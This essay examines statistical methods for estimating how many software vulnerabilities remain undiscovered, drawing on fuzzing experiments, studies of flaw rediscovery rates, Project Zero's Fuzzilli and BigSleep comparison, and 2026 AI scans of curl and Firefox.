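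Suppose the weaker searcher from the earlier example makes ten separate runs over the full pool and nobody patches anything until the end. It will find about 83 different flaws, including 19 found in only one run and 10 found in exactly two. Chao2 estimates that about 16 more flaws remain unseen, for a total of 99, close to the true total of 100. The declining-catch method from fisheries gave an estimate of 64 for the same pool, because patching after each search removed the easy flaws and left no record of how rarely the hard ones were found.

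The ten runs also indicate how many new flaws an eleventh would find. They produce about 450 reports in all, and 19 of these describe a flaw that no other run found. About 4 percent of the eleventh run's 45 reports, or about two, should therefore describe new flaws.

If the pool also contained 50 very hard flaws, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being found per run, the ten runs would probably find at most one of them, and Chao2 would still estimate a pool of about 100 instead of 150. Rarely found flaws can help estimate how many others of similar difficulty remain, but they provide almost no information about flaws that are a hundred times harder to find.

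All these estimates depend on duplicate findings, which companies merge before they publish a total. If a company reports only that a model found 83 flaws in ten runs, outsiders can't estimate how many remain. They would also need to know how many flaws appeared in exactly one run and how many in exactly two, which the company could publish without describing any of the flaws.

### How well the estimates worked on real programs

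To test the formulas, Böhme fuzzed each of six programs ten times, for 100 hours each time. Within 12 hours, the average estimate of the total for four of the programs was within 10 percent of the number of paths known at the end. The other two took 48 hours. Very early estimates were poor. After one minute, the average estimate was about seven times too high for one program and only a tenth of the final number for another.

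The formulas also assume that each path's chance of being found stays constant. A fuzzer such as AFL violates this assumption because it saves inputs that reach new code and builds later inputs from them, which makes some paths easier to reach during the search. An AI model that looks for more examples of a mistake it has just found would violate it too. Böhme found that the resulting bias in the estimates shrinks as discoveries slow down.

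A 100-hour run is also a weak standard for programs with many paths still undiscovered. For libxml2, which reads XML files, the estimated total rose from about 8,800 paths after 6 hours to 9,900 after 48 hours and 11,600 after 100. When Böhme extended the runs to 800 hours, AFL found 10,846 paths on average, more than the totals estimated at 6 and 48 hours. A lower bound that keeps rising as data come in suggests that much remains to be found.

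These experiments counted paths because bugs are too rare to test the formulas well. Estimates for vulnerabilities would be based on far smaller counts, so they would be less certain.

### Flaws that a searcher can't reach

Each estimate covers only what the searcher could eventually find. Many file formats begin with a fixed code, and a fuzzer that hasn't yet guessed it tests only the part of the program that rejects bad files. The number of paths found then levels off as though the search were nearly complete, until an input happens to contain the code and many new paths appear at once. Böhme compares this with a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar.

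*More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, by Team Atlanta, shows how large the unreachable part of a pool can be. The team, which won a US government competition for automated bug-finding systems, built a test set of 54 known vulnerabilities in 22 Java projects. Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, triggered 8 of them with 3 processor cores and 12 hours per target. On half of the targets, it reached 95 percent of its final code coverage within 15 minutes. An estimate based on overlap between repeated Jazzer runs would probably have indicated that the search was nearly finished, even though 46 of the 54 vulnerabilities remained.

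Team Atlanta then tried its own system, Gondar, whose language-model agents read the code and pass promising inputs to Jazzer. The best configuration triggered 41 vulnerabilities, and Gondar triggered 35 of the 46 that Jazzer had missed. If both figures come from the same configuration, Gondar repeated 6 of Jazzer's 8, and the two-searcher formula gives 8 × 41 / 6, or about 55. The actual total is 54, but the estimate is this close partly by luck. One repeat more or fewer would have given 47 or 66, and the two searchers aren't independent, since Gondar contains Jazzer.

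Some flaws go undetected because no tool recognises them. A logic bug breaks an unwritten rule about how the software should behave, and according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. An estimate based on crashes therefore omits most logic bugs, however long the fuzzer runs. If an AI model finds 50 logic bugs in a program estimated to have 10 flaws left, the estimate may have been right about crashes and the model may have searched a different pool.

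### What more machines buy

Effort affects the overlap and the count unequally. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied almost 300 open-source programs with two fuzzers, using more than four years of processor time. They concluded that finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines, while finding each additional bug in the same time takes a multiple of the machines needed for the previous one. Extra machines therefore repeat known discoveries more easily than they make new ones.

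In their hypothetical example, Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines until a month passes without a new bug, then switches to 2.5 million machines and finds five new bugs in a month. Once Google has fixed those five, an attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would find at most five more.

Böhme and Falk simulated runs on that scale by taking runs of ordinary length and dividing the recorded times by the number of machines, so that six hours became under a minute on 512 machines. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead. It also builds the faster rediscovery of known bugs into the method, although that result follows from their mathematical model too. The data do show that new bugs take increasing effort to find, and imperfect sharing between machines would make that effort rise faster.

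Böhme and Falk's explanation is that the flaws' detectabilities span many orders of magnitude, as in the earlier pool with 20 flaws in each tenfold band. In that pool, each doubling of the number of tests adds about 6 flaws. If a fuzzer runs 10,000 tests and the maintainers fix what it finds, another 10,000 tests with the same fuzzer will find only about 6 more. The number of tests needed to find each new flaw would not rise in this way if all flaws were equally hard to find, or if only one were left.

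This makes a difference between two counts hard to interpret. If two tools get the same budget on the same copy of that program and one finds only 6 more flaws, the weaker tool would still need twice the budget to catch up. Böhme and Falk therefore recommend comparing fuzzers by how long they take to find the same bugs. When the budgets differ, the evaluator has to work out how many of the extra finds came from the larger budget. In a heavily searched program, a hundredfold increase in spending may add only a few dozen flaws, while in a neglected one a small budget is enough to find most of what a fuzzer can find.

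A given tool may also be unable to find the next flaw, however much is spent on it. Team Atlanta reran Jazzer with 50 cores for 24 hours, about 33 times the original computing effort, at a cost of $3,264, and it again triggered 8 vulnerabilities. Gondar triggered 35 with GLM-5, an inexpensive open model, for $392. More fuzzing within a realistic budget would not have closed that gap, so the gap is good evidence that the combined system is more capable, at least on this test set. These experiments don't show whether the cost of each new finding rises for AI models as it does for fuzzers.

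### Fuzzilli and BigSleep

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Google's security research team Project Zero, compares two searchers that work on the same code every day. It examines reports from April to September 2026 about V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. One searcher, Fuzzilli, is a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines. The other, BigSleep, uses a language model to review new code and write test cases for any bugs it discovers.

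Each rule for counting gives a different picture of the two tools.

| What counts as a find | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep led at first partly because it reported many configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli led among vulnerabilities partly because the reporting system failed to recognise some duplicates. For example, one of Fuzzilli's reports closed automatically on the day it was filed, most likely because a fix for another report had removed the same bug. Groß therefore counted a vulnerability as actionable only if nobody had marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour and at least one fix referred to it. Groß calls the result on that measure roughly a tie.

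In the live record, the two tools overlapped by 25 percent. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate overlap, perhaps partly because the tools run on different schedules. Fuzzilli usually starts testing a code change within a few hours, while BigSleep runs once a day, so if Fuzzilli finds a bug and a developer fixes it quickly, BigSleep may never see it. Project Zero also tested which vulnerabilities reported since 2023 each tool could find in principle, and there the overlap was roughly 60 percent.

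Groß's summary gives both percentages without a denominator. The next table applies the two-searcher formula to the 37 and 45 actionable vulnerabilities under three possible meanings of "overlap".

| Overlap as a share of | Pool if overlap is 25 percent | Pool if overlap is 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct vulnerabilities found | 102 | 54 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | 180 | 75 |
| BigSleep's 45 | 148 | 62 |

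On the first meaning, perhaps the most natural, an overlap of 25 percent implies about 16 shared vulnerabilities and 66 distinct ones, so 36 remain unfound. An overlap of 60 percent implies about 31 shared and 51 distinct, so only 3 remain. The same two counts are therefore consistent with the tools having found nearly all the vulnerabilities or having missed about a third of them.

The 60 percent figure comes from a different set of bugs, so the right-hand column shows only what would follow if the same overlap held for the 2026 finds. Vulnerabilities that people have already reported may be easier to find than those nobody has found. Some of the older ones may also have been in the training data for BigSleep's language model, which would raise the overlap. Besides the fixes, duplicate reports may affect the live figure. When both tools report the same bug, someone may mark the later report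 as a duplicate, which removes it from that tool's actionable count. The 37 and 45 may therefore be smaller than the numbers of vulnerabilities the tools found.

Both tools search newly added code, so the pool in this calculation contains at most the V8 flaws that programmers introduced during those months and that these two tools could find. The different strengths of a fuzzer and a language model raise the estimate, while any flaws that are easy for both lower it, so the true number may lie outside the range of 54 to 102.

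The counts of 45 and 37 also leave it uncertain which tool is more capable. With 25 percent overlap on the first meaning, BigSleep alone would have found about 29 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli alone about 21, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 60 percent overlap, the split would be about 14 to 6, which is somewhat stronger evidence for BigSleep but could still be luck. Groß gives no cost per bug, because Google has not tuned either system to find bugs as cheaply as possible, so an evaluator can't tell from these counts which tool would find more with the same budget. But at either level of overlap, each tool found vulnerabilities that the other missed, and Groß recommends that software makers use both.

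## Records of independent rediscovery

For Fuzzilli and BigSleep, Google has a record of what each tool found in the same code. For most software, the only evidence of overlap between searchers is the duplicate reports that maintainers happen to receive. A rediscovery is an independent discovery of a flaw that someone else has already found. The more common rediscoveries are, the more one search lowers the count of the next. Suppose a first search removes 200 flaws. The second searcher's count falls by 20 if it would have found 10 percent of them, and by 160 if it would have found 80 percent.

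Most records of rediscovery come from human finders and fuzzers. Researchers collected these records to settle an older dispute about whether people should look for software flaws and publish them.

### Rescorla's doubts about depletion

Announcing a flaw tells attackers about it, and many users are slow to install the patch. Rescorla therefore argued that publishing a flaw pays off only if attackers would probably have found it anyway. To estimate that chance, Rescorla assumed that each remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found. The probability that someone rediscovers a given flaw during the program's life is then at most

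flaws found during the program's life / all flaws in the program

On this assumption, rediscovery must be rare if searching barely depletes the pool. Rescorla looked for depletion in the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. Rescorla selected the programs with the most entries and dated each flaw by the release of the earliest version it affected, which left 1,391 flaws.

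If searching depletes the pool, people should find fewer of the flaws introduced in a given year as those flaws age. Rescorla tested this for each year from 1997 to 2000, and only the flaws from 1999 showed a clear decline (p < 0.01). All 1,391 flaws together did show a downward trend, and an exponential curve fitted to them implies that people find half of the flaws within about 2.8 years. But this overstates depletion, because many of the programs were only a few years old when the study ended and could not yet have contributed any old flaws. Rescorla concluded that the data gave only very weak support for depletion.

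The argument's weak point is its assumption that all flaws are equally likely to be found. Suppose a program has 20 easy flaws, each of which a year's search finds half the time, and 10,000 hard ones, each of which it finds once in a thousand times. The first searcher finds about 10 of each kind. A second searcher of the same ability, working on an unpatched copy, would find about 5 of those 10 easy flaws again and almost certainly none of the 10 hard ones. The rediscovery rate is 25 percent even though the first search found only 0.2 percent of the pool, so frequent rediscovery doesn't show that a pool is nearly empty. Rescorla considered a mixture like this more realistic than a rediscovery rate of zero.

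### Old code in OpenBSD

Rescorla had asked for better data, and in 2005 Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* provided a smaller but cleaner data set. It covered version 2.2 of OpenBSD, whose developers keep every past change to the source code public. Ozment could therefore find the dates when each flaw was written and repaired, instead of relying on a database's list of affected versions. Ozment chose OpenBSD as a favourable case for depletion because its developers look for flaws so actively.

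Between December 1997 and May 2000, people found 39 vulnerabilities that were already in version 2.2. Ozment fitted ten reliability models to the monthly counts, and two of them fitted acceptably. By one model's estimate, the version started with about 50 vulnerabilities, of which 11 remained. By the other's, it started with 43, of which 4 remained, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0 to 18 remaining. Even at the top of that interval, people had found about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in thirty months.

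Ozment did not treat this as proof. Rescorla had pointed out that models without depletion might fit the same data, and nobody had measured the finders' effort. According to a later note on the paper, readers should use the results of *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study by Ozment and Stuart Schechter with more data, instead of the original estimates. In the larger data set, depletion started later and was slower, but reports of flaws in OpenBSD's old code still declined over time. The estimate that only 4 to 11 flaws remained was therefore probably too low. The S-shaped models erred in the same direction in Alhazmi and Malaiya's tests.

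### How often people report the same flaw

Ozment also looked for rediscoveries directly, in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. The bulletins credit whoever reported each flaw, sometimes several people. To exclude teams that had worked together, Ozment checked the finders' published reports or wrote to them, and counted a rediscovery only if at least one finder said the work was independent. Of 182 vulnerabilities with a credited finder, 14 (7.7 percent) had two or three independent finders. For one flaw, Microsoft received three reports between 6 May and 7 July 2004.

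In *Taking Stock*, a much larger study published in July 2017, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They estimated that 15 to 20 percent of vulnerabilities are discovered independently by at least two parties within a year.

The Chrome data turned out to contain many false rediscoveries. The security blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) objected that the study had counted merged records as rediscoveries, although a merge doesn't show that two people found the flaw. Before the end of the month, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* that many of the duplicates came from Google's automatic fuzzing system, ClusterFuzz, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They also withdrew a claim about the US National Security Agency from the July version, which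 had suggested that rediscovery of flaws the government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

For the revised version of October 2017, Herr and colleagues checked the Chrome duplicates by hand. They required that two different parties had found the flaw, one of which could be Google or its fuzzer, and they kept only flaws in the stable release, the version that ordinary users run. They removed both duplicates of one Chrome flaw because one concerned a different program and nobody could reproduce the other.

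The corrections reduced Chrome's apparent rediscoveries from 468 to 195. Its rediscovery rate fell only from 13.8 to 10.8 percent, because the number of flaws in the sample also fell, from 3,397 to 1,798. Firefox's rate fell from 17.1 to 14.0 percent, and Android's data did not change. The table gives the revised figures beside Ozment's.

| Record | Years | Flaws | Rediscovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
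| Microsoft bulletins | 2002–2004 | 182 | 14 | 7.7% |
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Last four together | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private group's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) from 2002 to 2016. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of the vulnerabilities in such a stock within a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* gives corresponding figures of under 1 percent for the first ninety days and 40 percent over the whole life of the data set.

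The one-year figure of 5.7 percent is hard to reconcile with another of the study's results. Ablon and Bogart estimate that exploits survive for 6.9 years on average and that roughly a quarter do not last eighteen months. If the risk were constant, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13 percent become public in the first year, more than twice the one-year figure. The two results measure somewhat different things, but the gap suggests that even a yearly rate from a single data set depends a good deal on how it is calculated.

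### Why the rates differ

Rediscovery rates differ partly because they cover different lengths of time. In the private stock, the rate rises from under 1 percent at ninety days to 40 percent over fourteen years, so a rate without a time limit means very little. Herr and colleagues count time from the first report to the software's maker. They put Chrome's rate at 6.9 percent after one month, 9.5 percent after three months and about 10 percent after a year, and Android's at 13.9 percent after one month and 20.2 percent after three.

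Both curves are nearly flat after three months, more likely because the makers had patched most of the flaws than because everyone able to find them had already done so. A patch removes the flaw from the current version, and anyone who finds it later in an old version has little reason to report it. The "annual" rates for Chrome and Android are therefore mostly rates for the weeks or months before a patch. Someone connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects may take as little as seven days to issue a patch. That leaves little time for a second report, so the low rate for OpenSSL is weak evidence of how hard its flaws are to find.

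The Microsoft records also suggest that flaws are more likely to be rediscovered the longer they go unpatched. Ozment estimated that Microsoft usually took less than three months to produce a patch, but half of the 14 rediscovered flaws went unpatched for more than four months. A longer delay gives other finders more time, but with only 14 cases the difference could be chance.

Patching can't explain the low rate in the RAND study, because the private group kept its flaws secret and many stayed unpatched for years. If time were the only difference, those flaws should have had the higher rate. They did not, partly because the two studies count different events. In the bug trackers, a rediscovery counts when any two parties find the same flaw, even if one is the maker's own staff. In the RAND study, one party is always the private group, and the other has to make the flaw public. If a foreign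 intelligence service found the same flaw and also kept it secret, that would not count as a rediscovery.

The flaws also differed, because the private group collected ones it could exploit, whereas people report all sorts of flaws to software makers, including ones that are hard to exploit. Exploitable flaws are plausibly harder to find, though neither study shows this. If they are, outsiders would find fewer of them. Herr and colleagues accept that the two samples differ but still consider RAND's ninety-day figure too low. They also note that only about 127 of the private group's vulnerabilities had accurate dates and that RAND did not release the data for others to check.

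Many rediscoveries go unrecorded. In April 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other. OpenSSL's vulnerability page credits only Mehta, so Herr and colleagues did not include this case in the two rediscoveries they counted for OpenSSL. Adding it would raise OpenSSL's rediscovery rate from 3.5 to 5.3 percent. Software makers also often fail to record outside reports of flaws that their own staff had already found.

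Other errors inflate the count of independent rediscoveries. People sometimes submit a flaw several times under different names to collect more rewards, and a maintainer may merge two related flaws into one. Two finders who have never met may still not be independent, because when a well-known researcher publishes several flaws in one component, others start to look there. Chrome's bug tracker is more open than Android's, and Herr and colleagues suggest that this may be why so many of Chrome's duplicates arrive within a week of the original.

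For Chrome, rediscovery rates range from 4.6 percent, in a 2013 study by Matthew Finifter and colleagues, to the 13.8 percent that Herr and colleagues later corrected. These rates depend heavily on patching speed and record-keeping, which matters if an evaluator uses one of them as the chance that a new AI model will repeat an old find.

### Rediscovery as a measure of difficulty

If many people find the same flaw, it is probably easy to find. The number of flaws with several duplicates gives some idea of how much flaws vary in difficulty. Herr and colleagues report that about 20 percent of Chrome's rediscovered flaws had two or more duplicates, as did about 30 percent of Firefox's and Android's. If every flaw had been equally easy to find and had stayed open for the same time, chance would have produced only about 6 percent for Chrome, 7 percent for Firefox and 12 percent for Android. Some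 flaws therefore have far more duplicates than chance would explain, because they are easier to find or stay open longer.

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, used the probability of rediscovery to measure how hard flaws are to find. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders to report flaws. The study collected 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, from 2008 to 2022, and 6,066 for Firefox from 2012 to 2022. It counted a duplicate report as a rediscovery if it came from a different person than the original.

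The study first compared stable releases with development releases, which are early versions used mostly by testers. Flaws in stable releases have survived earlier rounds of testing, so they should be harder to find.

| | External reporters | Flaws rediscovered | Average days to patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 1,297 | 8.6% | 81 |
| Chromium, development | 198 | 4.3% | 12 |
| Firefox, stable | 413 | 9.3% | 74 |
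| Firefox, development | 285 | 12.4% | 103 |

In Firefox, people rediscovered flaws in development releases more often than flaws in stable releases, as expected. In Chromium, they rediscovered flaws in stable releases more often. This may be because those flaws waited almost seven times as long for a patch and more than six times as many outsiders reported flaws in stable releases, rather than because the flaws left after testing were easy to find.

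Atefi and colleagues removed the effect of patching by estimating, for each week, the chance that a still-unpatched flaw would be rediscovered. Their fitted curves gave a chance of roughly 1.1 percent in the fourth week for development releases of both Chromium and Firefox, compared with 0.9 percent for Chromium's stable releases and 0.6 percent for Firefox's. Fewer outsiders were searching the development releases, so the flaws there were probably easier to find by a wider margin than these figures suggest. However, the number of outside reporters is a poor measure of effort because it leaves out the browser makers' own staff and fuzzers, which may do much of their work on development releases.

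This is some of the best evidence that testing removes the easier flaws first. It also shows that raw rediscovery rates can put groups of flaws in the wrong order of difficulty when one group has been open for longer.

The chance of rediscovery also falls quickly with time, even for flaws that remain unpatched. For Chromium as a whole, the fitted curve gives a chance of about 1 percent on the first day after the original report, 0.2 percent on the tenth day and 0.04 percent on the hundredth. A mixture of easy and hard flaws would produce such a decline, as it does in Littlewood's model. Atefi and colleagues conclude that a limited pool of flaws is quick to find, and that others may stay hidden for a long time.

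Discoveries might also cluster for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as several people examining new code as soon as it appears. Atefi and colleagues considered whether people who found flaws in development releases waited to report them until the flaws reached a stable release, in order to earn more money. They found no evidence that either maker paid more for flaws in stable releases.

### Severity, type and attention

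The results by severity show how hard it is to separate difficulty from attention. The next table ranks the severity levels by how often people rediscovered flaws at each level, and gives the average number of days before a patch.

| Severity | Chromium, rediscovery | Chromium, days | Firefox, rediscovery | Firefox, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Most often | 28 | One of the top two | 24 |
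| High | Less often than low | 38 | One of the top two | 55 |
| Moderate | Less often than low | 47 | Least often | 133 |
| Low | Second | 114 | Third | 183 |

In both browsers, people rediscovered critical flaws more often than moderate or low-severity ones, even though the makers patched critical flaws fastest. Critical flaws may be easier to find, but they also earn the largest rewards, so more people look for them. Atefi and colleagues think rewards explain part of the pattern. They suggest that people rediscovered low-severity flaws more often than moderate ones because low-severity flaws are shallow. But in both browsers the makers also took longest to patch low-severity flaws, and that delay may be enough to explain the difference.

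Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes for other firms, show the opposite pattern. According to Herr and colleagues, finders rediscovered 16.9 percent of Bugcrowd's most severe flaws, 28.1 percent of those in the second of its five severity tiers and 25.8 percent of those in the third. Severity therefore can't serve as a general substitute for difficulty.

How often people rediscover a flaw also depends on its type. In Chromium, they most often rediscovered flaws in permissions, which control what a program or user may do. Of the ten types Atefi and colleagues compared, these also had the longest average wait for a patch, 103 days, so people may have rediscovered them more often because they had longer to find them. In Firefox, the most frequently rediscovered type was incorrect type conversion, in which a program treats one kind of data as another. Those flaws were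 patched in 25 days on average, faster than any other type, so a long wait can't explain the result. Either they are easier to find or many people were looking for them at once. Among the parts of each program, people most often rediscovered flaws in Chromium's browser interface and in Firefox's networking code.

The makers' own staff and tools found a different mix of flaws than outsiders did. Chromium's internal reports most often described errors at the boundaries of memory buffers, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory after the program has released it. Attackers differed from both groups in some ways. They exploited the most Firefox flaws in XPConnect, a component that rarely appeared in outsiders' reports, although the study could identify only 18 exploited Firefox flaws in all. A flaw that bounty hunters never rediscover may therefore still be easy to find for someone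 with other skills.

### When many people run the same model

Ozment listed similar tools first among the likely causes of rediscovery. When a new kind of flaw becomes known, finders also look for it in the same popular programs, and when a new target becomes fashionable, many of them search it at the same time. For example, people published 22 vulnerabilities in graphics libraries between August and October 2004. A newly released AI model could combine these causes, since it gives thousands of people the same new technique in the same week and many of them will try it on the same well-known programs.

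Suppose 100 people each run the same model once on a program. The model finds a certain flaw in 30 percent of its runs, while a typical human expert or a different model would find it once in 1,000 attempts. The maintainers can expect about 30 reports of the flaw. These reports would show only that the flaw is easy for this model to find, which the maintainers could have learned by running the model 100 times themselves. But by the measure that Atefi and colleagues used, the flaw would look like one of the easiest in the program.

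If the maintainers patch that flaw, the next person to run the same model loses a likely find, but a human expert loses almost nothing. Someone comparing models who treated the 30 reports as 30 independent searches would conclude that any competent tool would have found the flaw, and would give the model too little credit for finding it. They would also overestimate how much the patch reduced a different model's findings.

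Herr and colleagues count two finders who use the same fuzzer as two independent parties. This makes sense for their purpose, because an attacker can run the same fuzzer, and a flaw that a widely available tool can find needs an urgent patch whoever reports it. An evaluator who wants to measure difficulty, however, would have to know which tool each finder used. Two reports from users of different models are better evidence that a flaw is easy in general than two reports from users of one model, which are closer to two runs by one searcher. Reports from different models are weaker evidence if the models were trained on much the same data and therefore miss the same flaws.

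The number of duplicates also depends on how many people can use the model. In the example, 1,000 users would report the same flaw about 300 times and a single user would report it at most once, although the model and the flaw are the same. A company that searches with an unreleased model will therefore see few duplicates, even if its finds are no harder than those of a public model.

Even the lower figure for the overlap between BigSleep and Fuzzilli, 25 percent, is above most of the rediscovery rates for human finders, although the two are different kinds of tool. The percentages aren't comparable because the two tools search the same new code every day, while a human who reports a flaw in Chrome may be the only person to have read that part of the program in years.

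## Successive AI searches of curl and Firefox

In 2026, several AI tools searched curl and Firefox one after another, and the maintainers fixed much of what each tool found before the next one started. Mythos Preview found one new vulnerability in curl and 271 in Firefox. Nobody published results for an older model on the same depleted code, so readers must infer from other evidence how much of each count is due to the model.

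### Two readings of the curl scan

Before Mythos, three AI tools did most of the scanning of curl: AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security. Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that these tools prompted two to three hundred fixes, probably a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities that received CVE identifiers. Anthropic then offered open-source projects access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed the contract and waited for weeks, but eventually someone who already had access ran a scan and sent him the report on 6 May. It described about twenty bugs, with barely any false positives. The one confirmed vulnerability got curl's lowest severity rating.

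Stenberg accepted that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, but he saw no sign that Mythos was more advanced. He said it might be "a little bit better", but concluded that the excitement about it was mostly marketing.

There are good reasons for this reading. Stenberg's team had assessed the findings of all these tools, so he was judging their quality as well as their number. Mythos, like the other tools, found familiar kinds of error. Depletion is also a weaker excuse for a model that is supposed to be much stronger, because such a model should do well on the hard flaws that earlier searches leave behind.

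The raw counts don't show that Mythos was worse than the earlier tools, even before any correction for depletion, because they don't account for effort. The earlier tools led to two to three hundred fixes in eight to ten months, or between 20 and 38 a month, but there were at least three of them and they may have scanned the code many times. Mythos found about twenty bugs in one scan. That scan yielded one vulnerability, which isn't clearly a worse rate than the dozen from all the earlier searches together.

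The single vulnerability could mean that curl had few flaws left, that one scan was a weak test, or that Mythos was no better than its predecessors.

### The flaws that remained in curl

Curl still had many flaws when Mythos scanned it. Version 8.20.0 came out on 29 April, a week before the scan, and curl's public vulnerability list now has 46 entries for that version, including the flaw Mythos found. The other 45 were almost certainly in the code Mythos scanned, unless a developer removed one during that week.

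Someone could have reported a few of the 45 flaws before 6 May, so not all of them were necessarily still undiscovered, but at least ten were new. The curl advisories reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN678* (2026) show that seven people or teams reported those ten between 8 and 22 May. Curl fixed another seven in June, and their CVE numbers are all higher than the Mythos flaw's, which suggests that they were also reported later. It published the remaining 28 in September and October.

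The figure of 45 is a lower bound on what the scan missed, because it leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet. But it could be slightly too high, because the scan's report contains a couple of dozen minor notes besides its five main findings, and one of those notes might describe a flaw that later got an identifier.

Many of the missed flaws were old. Of the 17 others that curl fixed in June, eight had been present since some version in the 7 series, according to curl's page for version 8.20.0. One was 25 years old (Paganini, 2026, *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*). These had survived years of fuzzing and the earlier AI scans. Four others entered the code in versions 8.16.0 to 8.18.0, so the earlier AI tools had less time to find them. New code also kept adding flaws after the scan. Of the 33 flaws listed for version 8.21.0, at least five were not in 8.20.0.

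Stenberg had not expected curl to have almost no bugs left to find. A week before the scan, in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), he looked at graphs of curl's bug fixes and saw no sign that the fixes were starting to decline. He called data from a single project "super weak" grounds for statistical conclusions.

The explanation that few flaws were left is therefore wrong as stated, but many flaws may have remained that were each hard to find. There were many later finders, and they had five months. According to the *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), curl was receiving more than one security report a day by May, twice the rate of 2025. If each of the 45 flaws had only a small chance of turning up in any one search, a good searcher could easily find only one of them in a single scan, while many searchers found dozens by October.

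The severity of the flaws also fits this version. Curl rated 14 of the 18 flaws fixed in June as low and four as medium. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for an October talk, Stenberg (2026) wrote that new findings tend to be less serious. That same month, however, curl fixed its first high-severity flaw since 2023.

### One scan as a trial

Stenberg later published the scan's full report, *curl security review log* (2026), which lets readers check how thorough the trial was. The model read about 64,000 of the 178,000 lines one by one and searched the rest for particular patterns. In its plan, the model wrote that curl is among the most heavily audited programs of its kind and that finding anything in the most used parts was unlikely, so it concentrated on recent changes, obscure protocols and code for unusual platforms. This was a sensible response to depletion, but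 the scan therefore put the least effort into the parts that earlier searchers had examined most, and only lightly tested whether they had missed anything there.

The scan also had a strict rule for what counted as a finding. The model had to trace the dangerous data to an outside source, check that no earlier code blocked it, and state a concrete consequence. Anything uncertain went into a separate list. The scan also treated one of its five findings as an addendum to another, to avoid inflating the count. A scan with looser rules might have reported more real vulnerabilities and more false ones.

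Yet the misses were not confined to code that the scan skipped. Later finders reported flaws in several areas that Mythos had examined.

| Area | Result of the Mythos scan | Flaws that others found |
|---|---|---|
| SASL, a system for logging in | Clean | Memory released twice, reported 14 May |
| WebSocket | Clean | Memory exhaustion, published in June; leak of memory contents, published in October |
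| HTTP/2 | Clean, with two minor notes | Use of released memory, published in June |
| TFTP | Clean | Confusion of uploads and downloads, published in October |
| Tricks with host names, including trailing dots | Clean | Cookie flaw involving a trailing dot, reported 13 May |
| Reuse of the wrong connection | Its one confirmed vulnerability | Two more, reported 8 and 13 May |

The last row is the most informative. In the second stage of the scan, Mythos sorted curl's 188 earlier vulnerabilities into eight types and looked for more examples of each. Its starting examples of wrongly reused connections included CVE-2026-5545. Two days after the scan, an outside researcher reported a flaw that curl's advisory describes as similar to that one. Mythos found no memory-safety flaws (errors in how a program handles its memory), but the later reports included at least five that were already in version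 8.20.0.

These misses show that the scan often failed to find a flaw even when looking for the right thing in the right file. They don't show whether Mythos would have failed again, because language models give different results from run to run and nobody has published a second run. Finding one vulnerability is also consistent with a wide range of abilities. If scans like this found three vulnerabilities on average, each independently of the others, about a fifth of them would still find one or none. The long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from nearly zero to about five and a half.

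Stenberg himself said that he hoped for more scans with Mythos and other models, over and over, until they stopped finding new problems.

### Other AI searches of the same code

A search in June gave much the same result as the Mythos scan. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, presumed that the engineer had used OpenAI's models. The engineer found 22 issues, and by 12 June the curl team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. If both searches took a similar amount of work, this supports the view that Mythos was no better than its competitors. But a week of an expert's time may be much more effort than one scan, and one vulnerability each is too few to rule out that either searcher is several times better than the other.

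AISLE provides stronger evidence. Its tool had searched curl before Mythos did, yet Paganini credits AISLE with 6 of the 18 vulnerabilities fixed in June. Curl's records for October credit it with at least 6 more, all already present in version 8.20.0. AISLE therefore found at least 12 of the 45 flaws that Mythos missed, so tools of the older kind had not found everything they could. However, AISLE may have improved its tool or changed the model inside it since the earlier scans, and it may have spent far more on curl than the one Mythos scan cost.

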